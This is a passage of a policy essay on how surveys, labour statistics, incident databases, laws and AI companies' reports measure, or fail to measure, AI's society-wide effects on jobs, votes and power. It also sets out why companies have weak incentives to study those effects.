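Different surveys produce very different estimates of AI use, even without changes in wording. Allen compares three from late 2025, in which about 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and about 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI.

Part of the difference comes from how the surveys count large employers. Suppose a town has nine shops with two workers each and a hospital with 982, and only the hospital uses AI. Then 10% of the town's employers use AI, but 98% of its workers work for one that does. In the US, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but provide 56% of jobs, and they use AI more than small firms do.

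Allen attributes much of the gap between 18% and 78% to this. However, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's own answers by employment and gets only 32%. Weighting alone therefore explains about 14 of the 60 percentage points. The rest must come from other differences between the surveys, such as who answers and what they count as use. The 78% comes from a survey of senior executives, who may feel pressure to say they use AI. The Census Bureau's respondents may think the question covers only important uses, or may not know what their colleagues do.

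Workers can also be wrong about whether they use AI. According to Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), some people use AI without knowing it, for example when it is part of software they already had, and a technical definition in a survey may not help them recognize it.

A yes-or-no question also gives little information about how much a firm has changed. A law firm where one partner tries a chatbot gives the same answer as an insurer that has automated its claims department. In the worker survey Allen cites, 41% used generative AI at work but only 12% used it daily. To find out more, the Census Bureau has added a supplement that covers 15 business functions, including finance, customer service and research. It also covers whether firms have retrained staff or changed how they work, and why some don't use AI (Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least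 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026)).

### What labour statistics would record

Suppose a large US company introduces an AI system and dismisses 300 people from a call centre. It may have to warn its state and local governments of a mass layoff, but those governments do not pass the notices to the federal government. Some of the workers claim unemployment benefits, and their claims appear in weekly figures, but Beech notes that in some years most unemployed people do not apply. The monthly household survey counts a worker only if her household is in the sample.

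States send the company's wage records to the Census Bureau, which links them into a dataset that follows workers from one employer to the next, with a delay of four to six months. This dataset would show that the 300 left, whether they found other jobs, and what those jobs paid. It wouldn't show that they had answered telephones, because it records each worker's industry but not occupation. Tax records can help researchers follow those who became self-employed, but may take a year or two to arrive.

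None of these sources records that the company had introduced an AI system. Each has a different gap, and Beech explains that researchers can't easily combine them because the agencies use different methods and restrict access. Job advertisements are more up to date, since a national database adds new ones daily, but they don't show whether anyone was hired. In one 2024 analysis, 18% to 22% of online listings were for jobs the employer never intended to fill.

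Statistical agencies have added little about AI to these labour surveys so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has sought comments on new AI questions for its survey of how people spend their time. Senators have asked for more. Sen. Young's office sent a letter about adding AI questions to existing surveys, and a bill described by Sen. Kelly's office (2026) would fund a regular supplement. But the older surveys are becoming harder to run. The Bureau says that people are increasingly reluctant to take part in the household survey and that the cost of reaching them is rising.

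Governments might not need a new survey to better track AI's effect on jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* notes that government researchers can link Census business surveys to employment records. They could compare hiring at firms that started using AI with hiring at similar firms that did not, before and after adoption. The linked records include workers' ages, so researchers could check whether the adopters had hired fewer people in their early twenties than the other firms had, which the anonymous payroll data behind the Stanford study can't show. They still couldn't separate workers by occupation, although some states have begun collecting job titles. Growing firms may also be quicker to buy AI, so researchers would have to choose the comparison firms carefully.

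### Public institutes and expert panels

Official statistics cover jobs and businesses much better than they cover beliefs, relationships or political influence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body best known for testing models before release, collects some data on these subjects. Its researchers helped run the persuasion experiments that found AI conversations more effective than static messages. They also found, in a survey, that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot in the week before the 2024 UK general election to help them decide how to vote. A later Institute survey found that a third of UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year.

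These are direct measurements of people rather than models, and they come from outside the companies, but most cover only one point in time. If the Institute asked the same questions in the same words every year, it could track changes in how much people rely on AI for advice and companionship.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers a wider range of effects, including those on jobs and human autonomy, but its experts review other people's research and collect no data of their own. The report is therefore useful for finding gaps in the research, such as the lack of systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread, but it can't fill them.

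The same is true of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members have a mandate to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report. Because the panel can represent countries that have few AI researchers and no AI companies, it may draw attention to effects that US data miss. But it will have little to review from countries where no statistical office collects data on AI.

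### What the law requires companies to report

Governments can also require companies to do some of the assessment. The EU's AI Act imposes a duty that is broad on paper. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

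Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Most leading Western developers have signed the part on safety, but Meta has not. Signatories to this part must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft, from November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research, but neither is among the four in the final version.

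Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. An appendix suggests several, including risks to economic security, democratic processes and public mental health, and risks from the concentration of power. But the Code gives companies much more discretion over these society-wide effects. A company has to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon, but it can conclude that the model poses no systemic risk to economic security and assess that risk no further.

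Of the four named risks, harmful manipulation is the closest to a society-wide effect. The Code describes it as a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. This definition probably wouldn't cover the invented case of the slightly biased assistant, because nobody was trying to persuade the 500,000 people who changed sides.

The duty also applies to each company's models separately. Suppose five companies' assistants all lean the same way, and each changes the minds of 100,000 people. Each company might reasonably judge its own contribution to be small, and the Code does not require anyone to assess their combined effect.

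Companies must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for initial reports, depending on the type of incident. Signatories also send the Office a detailed report on each model, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that would help assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore write a good analysis of its model's effects on democracy that outside researchers never see.

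California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, an AI committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or an AI evading its developer's or user's control.

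The words "single incident" exclude almost every effect that monitors would look for. If AI led thousands of employers to cut a total of 100,000 jobs that each paid $50,000 a year, the workers would lose $5 billion in wages in a year. The law would not count this as a catastrophe, because the cuts would not be a single incident and lost wages are not property damage.

Unlike national statistics, California's law covers AI companies' internal use of their own models. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual summaries of these reports. The assessments could give officials some warning of dangerous internal deployment, but the law doesn't require companies to disclose how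 much of their research is done by AI.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely resembles California's law and covers much the same kinds of harm. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than California's 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

An Illinois law in force since January 2026 applies to employers rather than AI developers. It bans them from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal, even unintentionally, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI in these decisions. The law therefore addresses AI's everyday effects on work much more directly than rules for developers do. But employers have to notify workers, not a statistical agency, so the notices don't provide a count of how many decisions AI influences or show who is worse off as a result.

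### Collecting incidents

Independent groups collect reports of harm without waiting for companies to submit them. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on people sending in links to news stories and other public reports. Volunteers and staff check whether each report describes an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. They group reports of the same event, so fifty articles about one wrongful arrest count as one incident.

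The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, uses a more automated method. Its monitor scans news articles from around the world, uses AI models to identify and classify those that describe actual or potential harm from AI, and groups articles about the same event. This covers far more articles than volunteers could read, but software changes may alter the count, just as a new model can alter the results of Anthropic's Clio.

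Both counts depend heavily on what journalists report. Suppose AI causes 1,000 similar cases of fraud every month and newspapers report 2% of them, or 20. If editors become more interested in AI and report 4%, the count doubles to 40 although the amount of fraud has not changed. The count may also fall while the number of victims rises, because ordinary cases are no longer news once AI fraud is common. A researcher could partly correct for this by comparing the count with police or bank records, where those identify the use of AI.

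Slow changes give journalists even less to report. A newspaper may cover a publisher that replaces its illustrators with AI, and the story could enter a database as an incident. But the payroll records suggest that young workers fared worse mainly because firms hired fewer of them. When a firm never advertises a job, journalists have no event to report, and the graduate who would have filled it has no way of knowing. The OECD's definition of an incident includes a "series of events", so it could cover such a change, but the monitor could include it only after somebody noticed the pattern and wrote about it.

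Incident databases remain useful for finding new kinds of harm. A single well-documented case can show that a kind of harm is possible and suggest questions for surveys to include.

### Governments' own use of AI

Monitoring can also cover governments themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested tracking AI's role in drafting policy as a sign of declining human influence, but governments disclose this role poorly. Although US agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and auditors have found errors and omissions in the lists.

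*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026), a pilot study, estimates governments' use of AI from documents those governments have already published. The paper compares this approach with that of the economist Armen Alchian, who in 1954 worked out from share prices that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium. Atkinson and O'Bryan ran 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese sources through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. They used documents from 2021, before ChatGPT, as the baseline.

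The program flagged almost nothing in the 2021 documents. In those from the first months of 2026, it flagged an average of 7% of the text from Chinese sources and 5% from US sources, with wide margins of error (2% to 12% and 1% to 11%). Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant increase. The highest figure, 13%, was for the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes many of the country's rules on AI. The highest among the US sources was 10%, for a journal that publishes essays on army doctrine.

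Documents from the White House's science and technology office showed no sign of AI writing, but the 2026 sample had only five. Even if AI had written one in ten of the office's documents, the chance of finding none in a sample of five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, also showed no sign, and its sample of 86 documents from 2026 makes that result much more informative. If AI had written one in ten documents there, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 8,600, assuming the program recognised AI writing.

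The method has other weaknesses. Officials can edit AI-written text until a detector misses it. Pangram has had little independent testing on Chinese, so the two countries' figures may not be comparable. Pangram's maker also helped fund the study. The program can't distinguish a minister who lets AI choose a policy from a clerk who uses it to tidy a press release, and that distinction matters most for judging whether people are losing influence.

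Still, anyone can repeat the test cheaply without a government's permission. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running it every month on a fixed set of sources and treating any increase as a reason to investigate further, for example through contracts or interviews. They also warn that publishing the results could lead to false accusations or encourage rival governments to adopt AI faster. The pilot has produced only one set of results so far, while several of the sources below publish regularly.

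| Body or project | Subject | Data source | Frequency | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau business survey | Firms' use of AI | Answers from businesses | Every two weeks | Two changes of wording, and little on how much firms use AI |
| US household survey | Employment and unemployment | Interviews | Monthly | Few people in each occupation, and no link to employers' AI use |
| US linked wage records | Workers' jobs and pay | Employers' reports to states | Quarterly, four to six months late | No occupations |
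| UK AI Security Institute | Models' abilities and some effects on people | Tests, experiments and surveys | Varies | Few repeated measurements of society |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Capabilities, risks and safeguards | Published research | Yearly | Collects no data |
| UN scientific panel | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Published research | Yearly | Collects no data |
| EU AI Office | Systemic risks of the most capable models | Companies' reports | For new models, major updates and serious incidents | Each company assesses its own models, and much stays unpublished |
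| California's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic risks and safety incidents | Companies' reports | After incidents, with annual summaries from 2027 | Excludes gradual effects |
| AI Incident Database | Harm and near-harm | Public reports, mostly news | Continuous | Depends on press attention |
| OECD incident monitor | Harm and potential harm | News articles | Continuous | Depends on press attention and automated sorting |
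| Public-documents pilot | Governments' use of AI in writing | Published documents | Once so far | Can't show who used AI or for what decision |

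## Do companies study society-wide effects less than other risks?

AI companies hold much of the information that governments lack, so it matters whether the companies use it to look for society-wide effects. Critics who say that companies neglect these effects may mean that companies don't study them, don't publish what they find, or don't act on it. For example, a company could measure how its chatbot changes people's votes, then neither publish the results nor act on them.

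The evidence is weakest on what companies study, because outsiders can count only the research that companies release. There is better evidence on what companies publish. Most disclose little about who uses their models and for what, although they are secretive about much else too. Companies explain in their safety frameworks how they will respond to dangerous abilities in a model, but not to changes in society.

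### What the research papers cover

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities. Strauss's team used an OpenAI model to help classify 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. The team also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight high-stakes topics, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. A paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

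On this count, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) dealt with a high-stakes topic. The total covers all their papers on generative AI, including those on making models faster or more capable, so the 4% is not a share of their safety research.

The universities' figure was 217 of 3,578 papers, or 6%. At that rate, companies would have published about 93 papers on these topics in just over five years, 26 more than the 67 they did publish. Commercial interests can't easily explain why university researchers also wrote so little about these topics. Testing a model is easier than studying what happens in a hospital that uses it, and Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely get the data they would need. The 4% therefore reflects AI research in general more than it reflects companies.

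Companies devoted a smaller share of their papers to misinformation than universities did (0.5% against 1.5%), but a larger share to factual errors (1.6% against 0.8%), which are also a product flaw that customers notice. Both groups devoted about 0.4% of their papers to persuasion, addiction and flattery of users, but that is only six company papers and 16 university papers, too few to support much of a conclusion.

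Keyword searches are also a crude way to find research on society. The search terms don't cover unemployment, wages or the concentration of power. The 2024 exposure study by Eloundou, an OpenAI researcher, and her colleagues would count only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "hiring". But a paper on using a language model to analyse company accounts could count as high-stakes research because it mentions finance. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were also safety research.

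Strauss and colleagues find that companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, 16% against 12%. But they also find that companies' safety research increasingly concentrates on testing and on alignment, which means getting models to behave as intended. Research on ethics and bias is much more prominent in universities. In a rough check using two AI models, only 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with what happens after release, and the share was similar for companies and universities.

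The imbalance predates this study and extends beyond companies. Most of the evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues found in 2023 also tested what models could do.

Strauss and colleagues' data also end just as Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing large studies of how people use AI. Those studies show that companies do some research on society-wide effects, but not how much effort they put into it compared with other risks.

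Counting papers can't show that either. Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. If a team doesn't publish its work, people counting papers can't tell that the team exists. Figures on each company's research staff and spending by topic would be much better evidence.

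### What developers report about new models

The reports that companies usually publish when they release a model are another way to see what they pay attention to. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 of these reports and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. It scored each source on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A source scored 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result.

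Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. Much of this gap could come from how the team found its sources. For example, if two of ten companies publish excellent reports on bias, scoring 3 each, and the other eight publish nothing about it, the companies average 0.6. If two of ten university teams publish equally good studies of bias and the other eight work on something else, a search for studies of bias finds only those two, so the universities average 3, even though both groups studied bias equally often.

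It is fairer to compare developers with each other, since all of them could have covered the same subjects when they released a model. Companies averaged 0.56 on their release reports, and universities that built models averaged 0.77. Both averages are below the score for a vague mention, so these universities also reported poorly.

Declines in reporting over time are harder to excuse, because developers can't blame a lack of methods when they have used those methods before. Meta reported in detail on bias in several early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Environmental reporting across all developers fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023.

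To find out why reporting was so patchy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies stayed silent to avoid looking bad. Another said the political climate had led their organisation to downplay bias. Others mentioned a lack of good tests and too few researchers. An organisation that fears bad publicity may have results it doesn't publish, while one without tests or staff may have no results. One interviewee said evaluations often went ahead only when they helped sell the product, affected business figures or were required by law, which suggests that some studies never begin. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common each reason is.

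The study leaves out effects on society, such as changes in trust, inequality, employment and the concentration of authority. Reuel and colleagues wanted subjects that a developer controls and can often assess without knowing how people will use the model. They also didn't score reports on weapons or hacking, so their results can't show whether companies give those risks more attention than effects on society.

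Companies that say little about bias or energy use may still say more about employment. Anthropic averaged only 0.51, below OpenAI's 0.74 and Google's 1.30, but it has published some of the most detailed data on how people use AI at work.

### What companies disclose about use and impact

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it disclosed. On average, companies earned 25% of the available points for usage data and 29% for impact.

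The seven questions on impact are narrower than the name suggests. They cover which products use the model, how many people use those products, how use divides between consumers and businesses, who the largest business and government customers are, and whether the company has published an assessment of the model's benefits. None covers employment or public trust, so a company could earn every point without studying either. Some of the answers, such as which firms use a model, would still help outsiders trace job losses to AI.

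Companies also disclose little about subjects other than use and impact. They averaged only 15% on the properties of their training data, 26% on computing and 32% on risks. However, three companies that mainly sell to other businesses, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, raise the averages considerably. The other ten, which include all the best-known companies, average about 12% for usage data and 13% for impact, compared with 22% for risks. These ten therefore disclose less about how people use their models than about how they test them for risks.

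| Company | Usage data | Impact | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 60% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 20% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each score is based on only five or seven questions, so a single disclosure can change it by 20 or 14 points. But the large differences between companies suggest that a company has considerable freedom to decide how much it reveals.

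The average score for the whole index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this as a decline in transparency, but they also changed most of the questions. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team adapted the other 36 from earlier ones. Some became stricter. In 2024, a company earned a point for even a vague description of what its model could do, while in 2025 it had to state which abilities it specifically trained the model for. A company that published the same document in both years could therefore lose a point.

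The group of companies and how the team collected information also changed. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, and many included facts they had never published before. In 2025 only seven submitted reports, and the team searched public sources for information on the other six, including newcomers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

Some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Six companies that were scored in both years lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral), so the newly added companies can't account for the whole drop. Researchers could apply the 2025 questions to the 2024 documents to separate the effect of stricter questions from that of greater secrecy. The index can't yet show a trend for usage data or impact, because the team kept only one earlier question on each subject.

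### The promise to research societal risks

In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to prioritise research on the societal risks of AI. Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score for the research commitment was 55%. Google scored 100%; OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored 75%; and Anthropic scored 50%.

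The average for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, was only 35%. On average, then, companies seem to have taken societal risks more seriously than dangerous abilities. But OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 100% on red-teaming and lower on societal risks.

Either comparison provides little information about society-wide effects. Wang and colleagues took their four questions from the text of the commitment: whether a company empowered its trust and safety team, did AI safety research, worked to advance privacy, and took steps to protect children. Anthropic earned the point for safety research through work on supervising models and understanding their inner workings. Adobe earned the point for protecting children by detecting and blocking known images of child abuse. This work is valuable, but a company could do all of it without studying how AI affects employment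 or elections.

The scores also reflect only what companies published. Anthropic lost two points because Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that it had advanced privacy or empowered its trust and safety team, though it may have done both.

Companies separately committed to discussing societal risks in their public reports on new models, and seven of the 16 received the point for this. Amazon got it for testing its models on hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, and Anthropic for testing on discrimination, stereotypes and weapons. In these reports, "societal risk" mostly means harmful output from a model.

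A company can therefore truthfully say that it researches societal risks even if critics are right that it has never studied a society-wide effect. The White House text made this confusion more likely because it named bias, discrimination and privacy as examples of societal risks but did not mention employment or the distribution of power.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to do

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 of them. Most cover two to four kinds of risk, drawn from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. None of the kinds of risk it lists is a change in society, such as higher unemployment or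 more concentrated power, though the review did not look specifically for thresholds for society-wide effects.

Two of the subjects that companies' frameworks cover come close to society-wide effects. Several frameworks cover AI that can automate AI research, which could be an early sign of much larger effects, and Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation. However, these thresholds are based on what a model can do. Claudia Sahm's proposal for recessions, by contrast, requires a response when unemployment itself rises by a set amount. If no single model reached a capability threshold, public trust could collapse without these frameworks requiring a response.

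Few companies explain why they leave risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 (an AI company from the United Arab Emirates) scored above 10% on this. All 12 companies scored 10% or less on having a process to find previously unidentified kinds of risk. A company without such a process could easily miss a society-wide effect that no researcher had predicted.

Under the general criteria in OpenAI's framework, a risk qualifies for tracking if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already possible with earlier technology), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Some society-wide effects could be severe enough. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI described severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. US employees receive roughly $15 trillion a year in pay and benefits, so a 2% fall would cost them $300 billion. Higher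 profits or lower prices might offset some of that loss for the country as a whole, but not necessarily for the people who lost their jobs.

Gradual effects don't meet the other criteria as easily. A decline in hiring over five years isn't instantaneous, and governments can try to reverse it. The kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear might be irreversible, but it is very hard to measure. Requiring that a risk be measurable makes sense for a policy built on thresholds, since a company needs a measurement to know when a threshold has been crossed. But the requirement also creates a circular problem, because a company won't track an effect until someone has found a way to measure it, and it has less reason to look for a way while the effect is outside its framework.

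Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, and OpenAI removed it in April 2025. The company said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for how its models should behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI does not explain why the categories it excludes fail its criteria.

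These other measures could stop a deliberate propaganda campaign. OpenAI also asks its models to be objective, but it could still miss an unintended lean as slight as the invented assistant's. Although OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, it still has obligations on harmful manipulation under the EU's Code of Practice, which it has signed.

Google DeepMind has given a clearer reason for leaving structural risks to others. Its April 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divides the risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It describes structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The paper sets these risks aside because each may need its own solution and many require new norms or institutions that an AI developer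 can't create alone.

This is a good reason not to expect an AI company to solve structural risks by itself, but a weaker reason for it not to measure them. Google can't set employment policy, but it can measure how businesses use its models and give the results to the people who do. The decision also concerns the scope of one technical safety paper, not all of the company's work. Weidinger and colleagues, who argued in 2023 for more evaluation of systemic effects, also worked at Google DeepMind.

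Frameworks are an incomplete record of what companies do, and they change. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. A company can also act without a threshold, as OpenAI does when it bans political campaigning. In their frameworks, companies have left themselves free to decide, after seeing the figures, whether a change in society calls for any response, but this doesn't prove that they ignore society-wide effects.

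## Why might a company not investigate society-wide effects?

A company can leave a society-wide effect unstudied without wishing anyone harm, because the study may cost more than the company expects to gain from it. If the company considers only its own finances, it will pay for a study when

company's share of the loss × size of the loss × chance that the study averts it × discount for delay > cost of the study

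### A study worth twenty times its cost

Suppose a $50 million study of AI's effects on jobs has a 10% chance of averting a $10 billion loss, because it might prompt governments and employers to act in time. On average the study is worth $1 billion to society, or 20 times its cost. But an AI company would bear only a small share of the loss, mainly through customers who could no longer afford its products. If that share is 1%, the study is worth $10 million to the company, $40 million less than it costs.

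The other 99% is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. For example, a clerk who loses her job is not a party to the contract between her employer and the AI company. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* compares such harms with pollution and tobacco. The next edition, by Bengio and colleagues, adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many society-wide effects are all three.

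Delay makes the study less attractive, because people value a dollar in ten years less than a dollar today. The discount rate says how much less per year. If the company uses a rate of 15%, society uses 3%, and the loss lies ten years off, the study is worth

to the company: $10 million / 1.15¹⁰ ≈ $2.5 million

to society: $1 billion / 1.03¹⁰ ≈ $744 million

In this example, the company's small share of the loss matters far more than its high discount rate. If it used society's 3% rate, the study would still be worth only $7.4 million to it. If it kept its 15% rate but had to bear the whole loss, the study would be worth $247 million to it, and it would pay for the study.

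A company has less reason to investigate a society-wide effect if it expects governments to ignore the findings. A study might have a 40% chance of detecting the effect, and governments might have a 25% chance of responding well if it does. The study would then have a 10% chance of leading to a good response.

These figures are invented, and there is little direct evidence on how AI companies make such decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* noted in January 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so its concern rested on economic theory and research in other industries. The interviews by Reuel and colleagues provide some support. One interviewee said that companies focus on toxic output, which their risk management already covers, because they worry about their reputation, and that bias and unequal performance threaten their reputation less.

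### Competition for speed and staff

Competition could make the problem worse. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. However, this better explains a lack of testing before release than a lack of research on society-wide effects. A company can study AI's effect on jobs while it continues to sell the product, without delaying a release.

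Competition can improve safety when customers notice the problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. An agency's reputation would suffer if its chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

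In the same model, the company that makes the language model may spend too little on safety training, because it pays for the training before it negotiates its fees and its customers keep some of the benefit. For example, if the training costs $6 million and saves customers $10 million, but the company can raise its fees by only $5 million, it won't do the training.

Tsoy considers only minor errors and excludes catastrophic risks. An AI company has even less reason to spend money on studying society-wide effects than on reducing minor errors. For example, a travel agency will pay extra for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but it won't pay extra because the chatbot's maker has studied unemployment among travel agents.

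Companies also compete for staff. A researcher who can analyse millions of conversations to study dependence on AI can use the same skills to make the product more popular. Strauss and colleagues cite a report that companies are integrating their research and product teams more closely, which could make researchers more likely to work on the product's popularity. Some developers interviewed by Reuel and colleagues blamed a shortage of researchers.

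A shortage of staff is a convincing explanation for a small developer, but less so for the largest companies. The Anthropic Institute started with about 30 people. Even at $1 million a year each, a team that size would cost $30 million a year, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing. If such a company has no team like this, the more likely reason is that it prefers to spend the money on something else.

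### Planning horizons shorter than the effect

Companies discount the future more heavily than they should under standard theory. Under that theory, a firm should invest in any project that returns more than its cost of capital, which is what it has to pay lenders and shareholders for their money. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, collected the discount rates that about 3,000 firms in 20 countries mentioned in calls with financial analysts. These rates were on average 3 percentage points higher than the firms' cost of capital.

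For a company with a cost of capital of 9%, a gain of $10 million in ten years is worth $4.2 million today. If the company uses a discount rate of 12% instead, it values the gain at $3.2 million, about a quarter less. Among US firms, the average gap between the discount rate and what the firm believed its cost of capital to be grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 points in 2020. Most firms change their discount rates less than once every five years, so falling interest rates didn't lead them to value future gains much more.

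The data cover listed firms in general, and AI companies may be different. They already spend heavily on data centres and research that may take years to pay off, which suggests they can plan ahead when they expect to collect the returns. Some of their leaders also expect very large effects from AI within a few years. If the loss in the example were two years away instead of ten, the study would be worth $7.6 million to the company, which is three times as much as before but still far below the cost.

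### Effects outside the company's records

Studying data they have already recorded costs companies the least, but records of conversations don't show whether a user later lost her job or changed her vote. To find out, a company would have to run surveys, buy payroll data or persuade a government to share its records.

This makes a study more expensive and less likely to succeed. If incomplete data reduced the chance of averting the loss from 10% to 2%, the study would still be worth $200 million to society, before any discount for delay, but only $2 million to the company. Companies may therefore concentrate on effects that are easy to see in their records, even if other effects are larger. Similarly, one person whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that offensive content gets more attention than other social impacts partly because it is easier to define and measure.

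Incomplete records make research harder, but they don't excuse a company that has never asked anyone for the missing data. A company can combine its own records with other people's. Anthropic has already linked a survey of its users to samples of their sessions. It could also ask users for permission to follow up with them a year later, or give a payroll firm figures on AI use by occupation.

### No team answerable for the effect

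A company may also fail to investigate because it is nobody's job. If a model is good at designing weapons, the company's safety framework specifies who must respond. But if young people's employment falls, each team could have an accurate reason for not investigating. The product team can say that it builds what customers want, the safety team can say that no model crossed a threshold, and the policy team can say that employment is the government's responsibility.

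OpenAI's reorganisation in 2024 is a mixed example. That October, when Miles Brundage left the company, OpenAI disbanded the team he led, AGI Readiness, which had advised it on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. The team's economic researchers moved to a group under OpenAI's chief economist, who later co-wrote the 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI continued its economic research but no longer had a team for the broader question of readiness.

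A company can give questions about society-wide effects to a permanent team, as Anthropic did with the Anthropic Institute. That makes research more likely, though it doesn't settle who must act on the results. The team may also reflect the company's priorities more than it shapes them. Leaders who don't care about these effects can close the team or give it little to do.

### Effects of many companies' products together

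A company that studies only its own products, even carefully, will miss some effects. Suppose ten companies have equally popular assistants like the slightly biased one in the invented case, and each assistant shifts its users' support for a policy by half a percentage point. Each company would measure that half-point shift among its own users, whether or not the assistants all lean the same way. If they do, the overall shift is also half a point. If each leans in a random direction, the shifts partly cancel out, and the typical overall shift is only about 0.5 / √10, or 0.16 points.

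Different AI assistants might well be biased in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues note that even models developed separately can process information in similar ways. Many products also run on the same few models, so one fault can affect hospitals, banks and schools at once.

A company also has less reason to pay for a study when other companies share the benefits. Suppose five companies would each bear 2% of the $10 billion loss. The study is worth $20 million to each, so none will spend $50 million on it alone. If they shared the cost, each would pay $10 million for something worth $20 million. But each would do better if the other four paid, so they may never agree to share it.

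### How bank supervisors learned to watch the system

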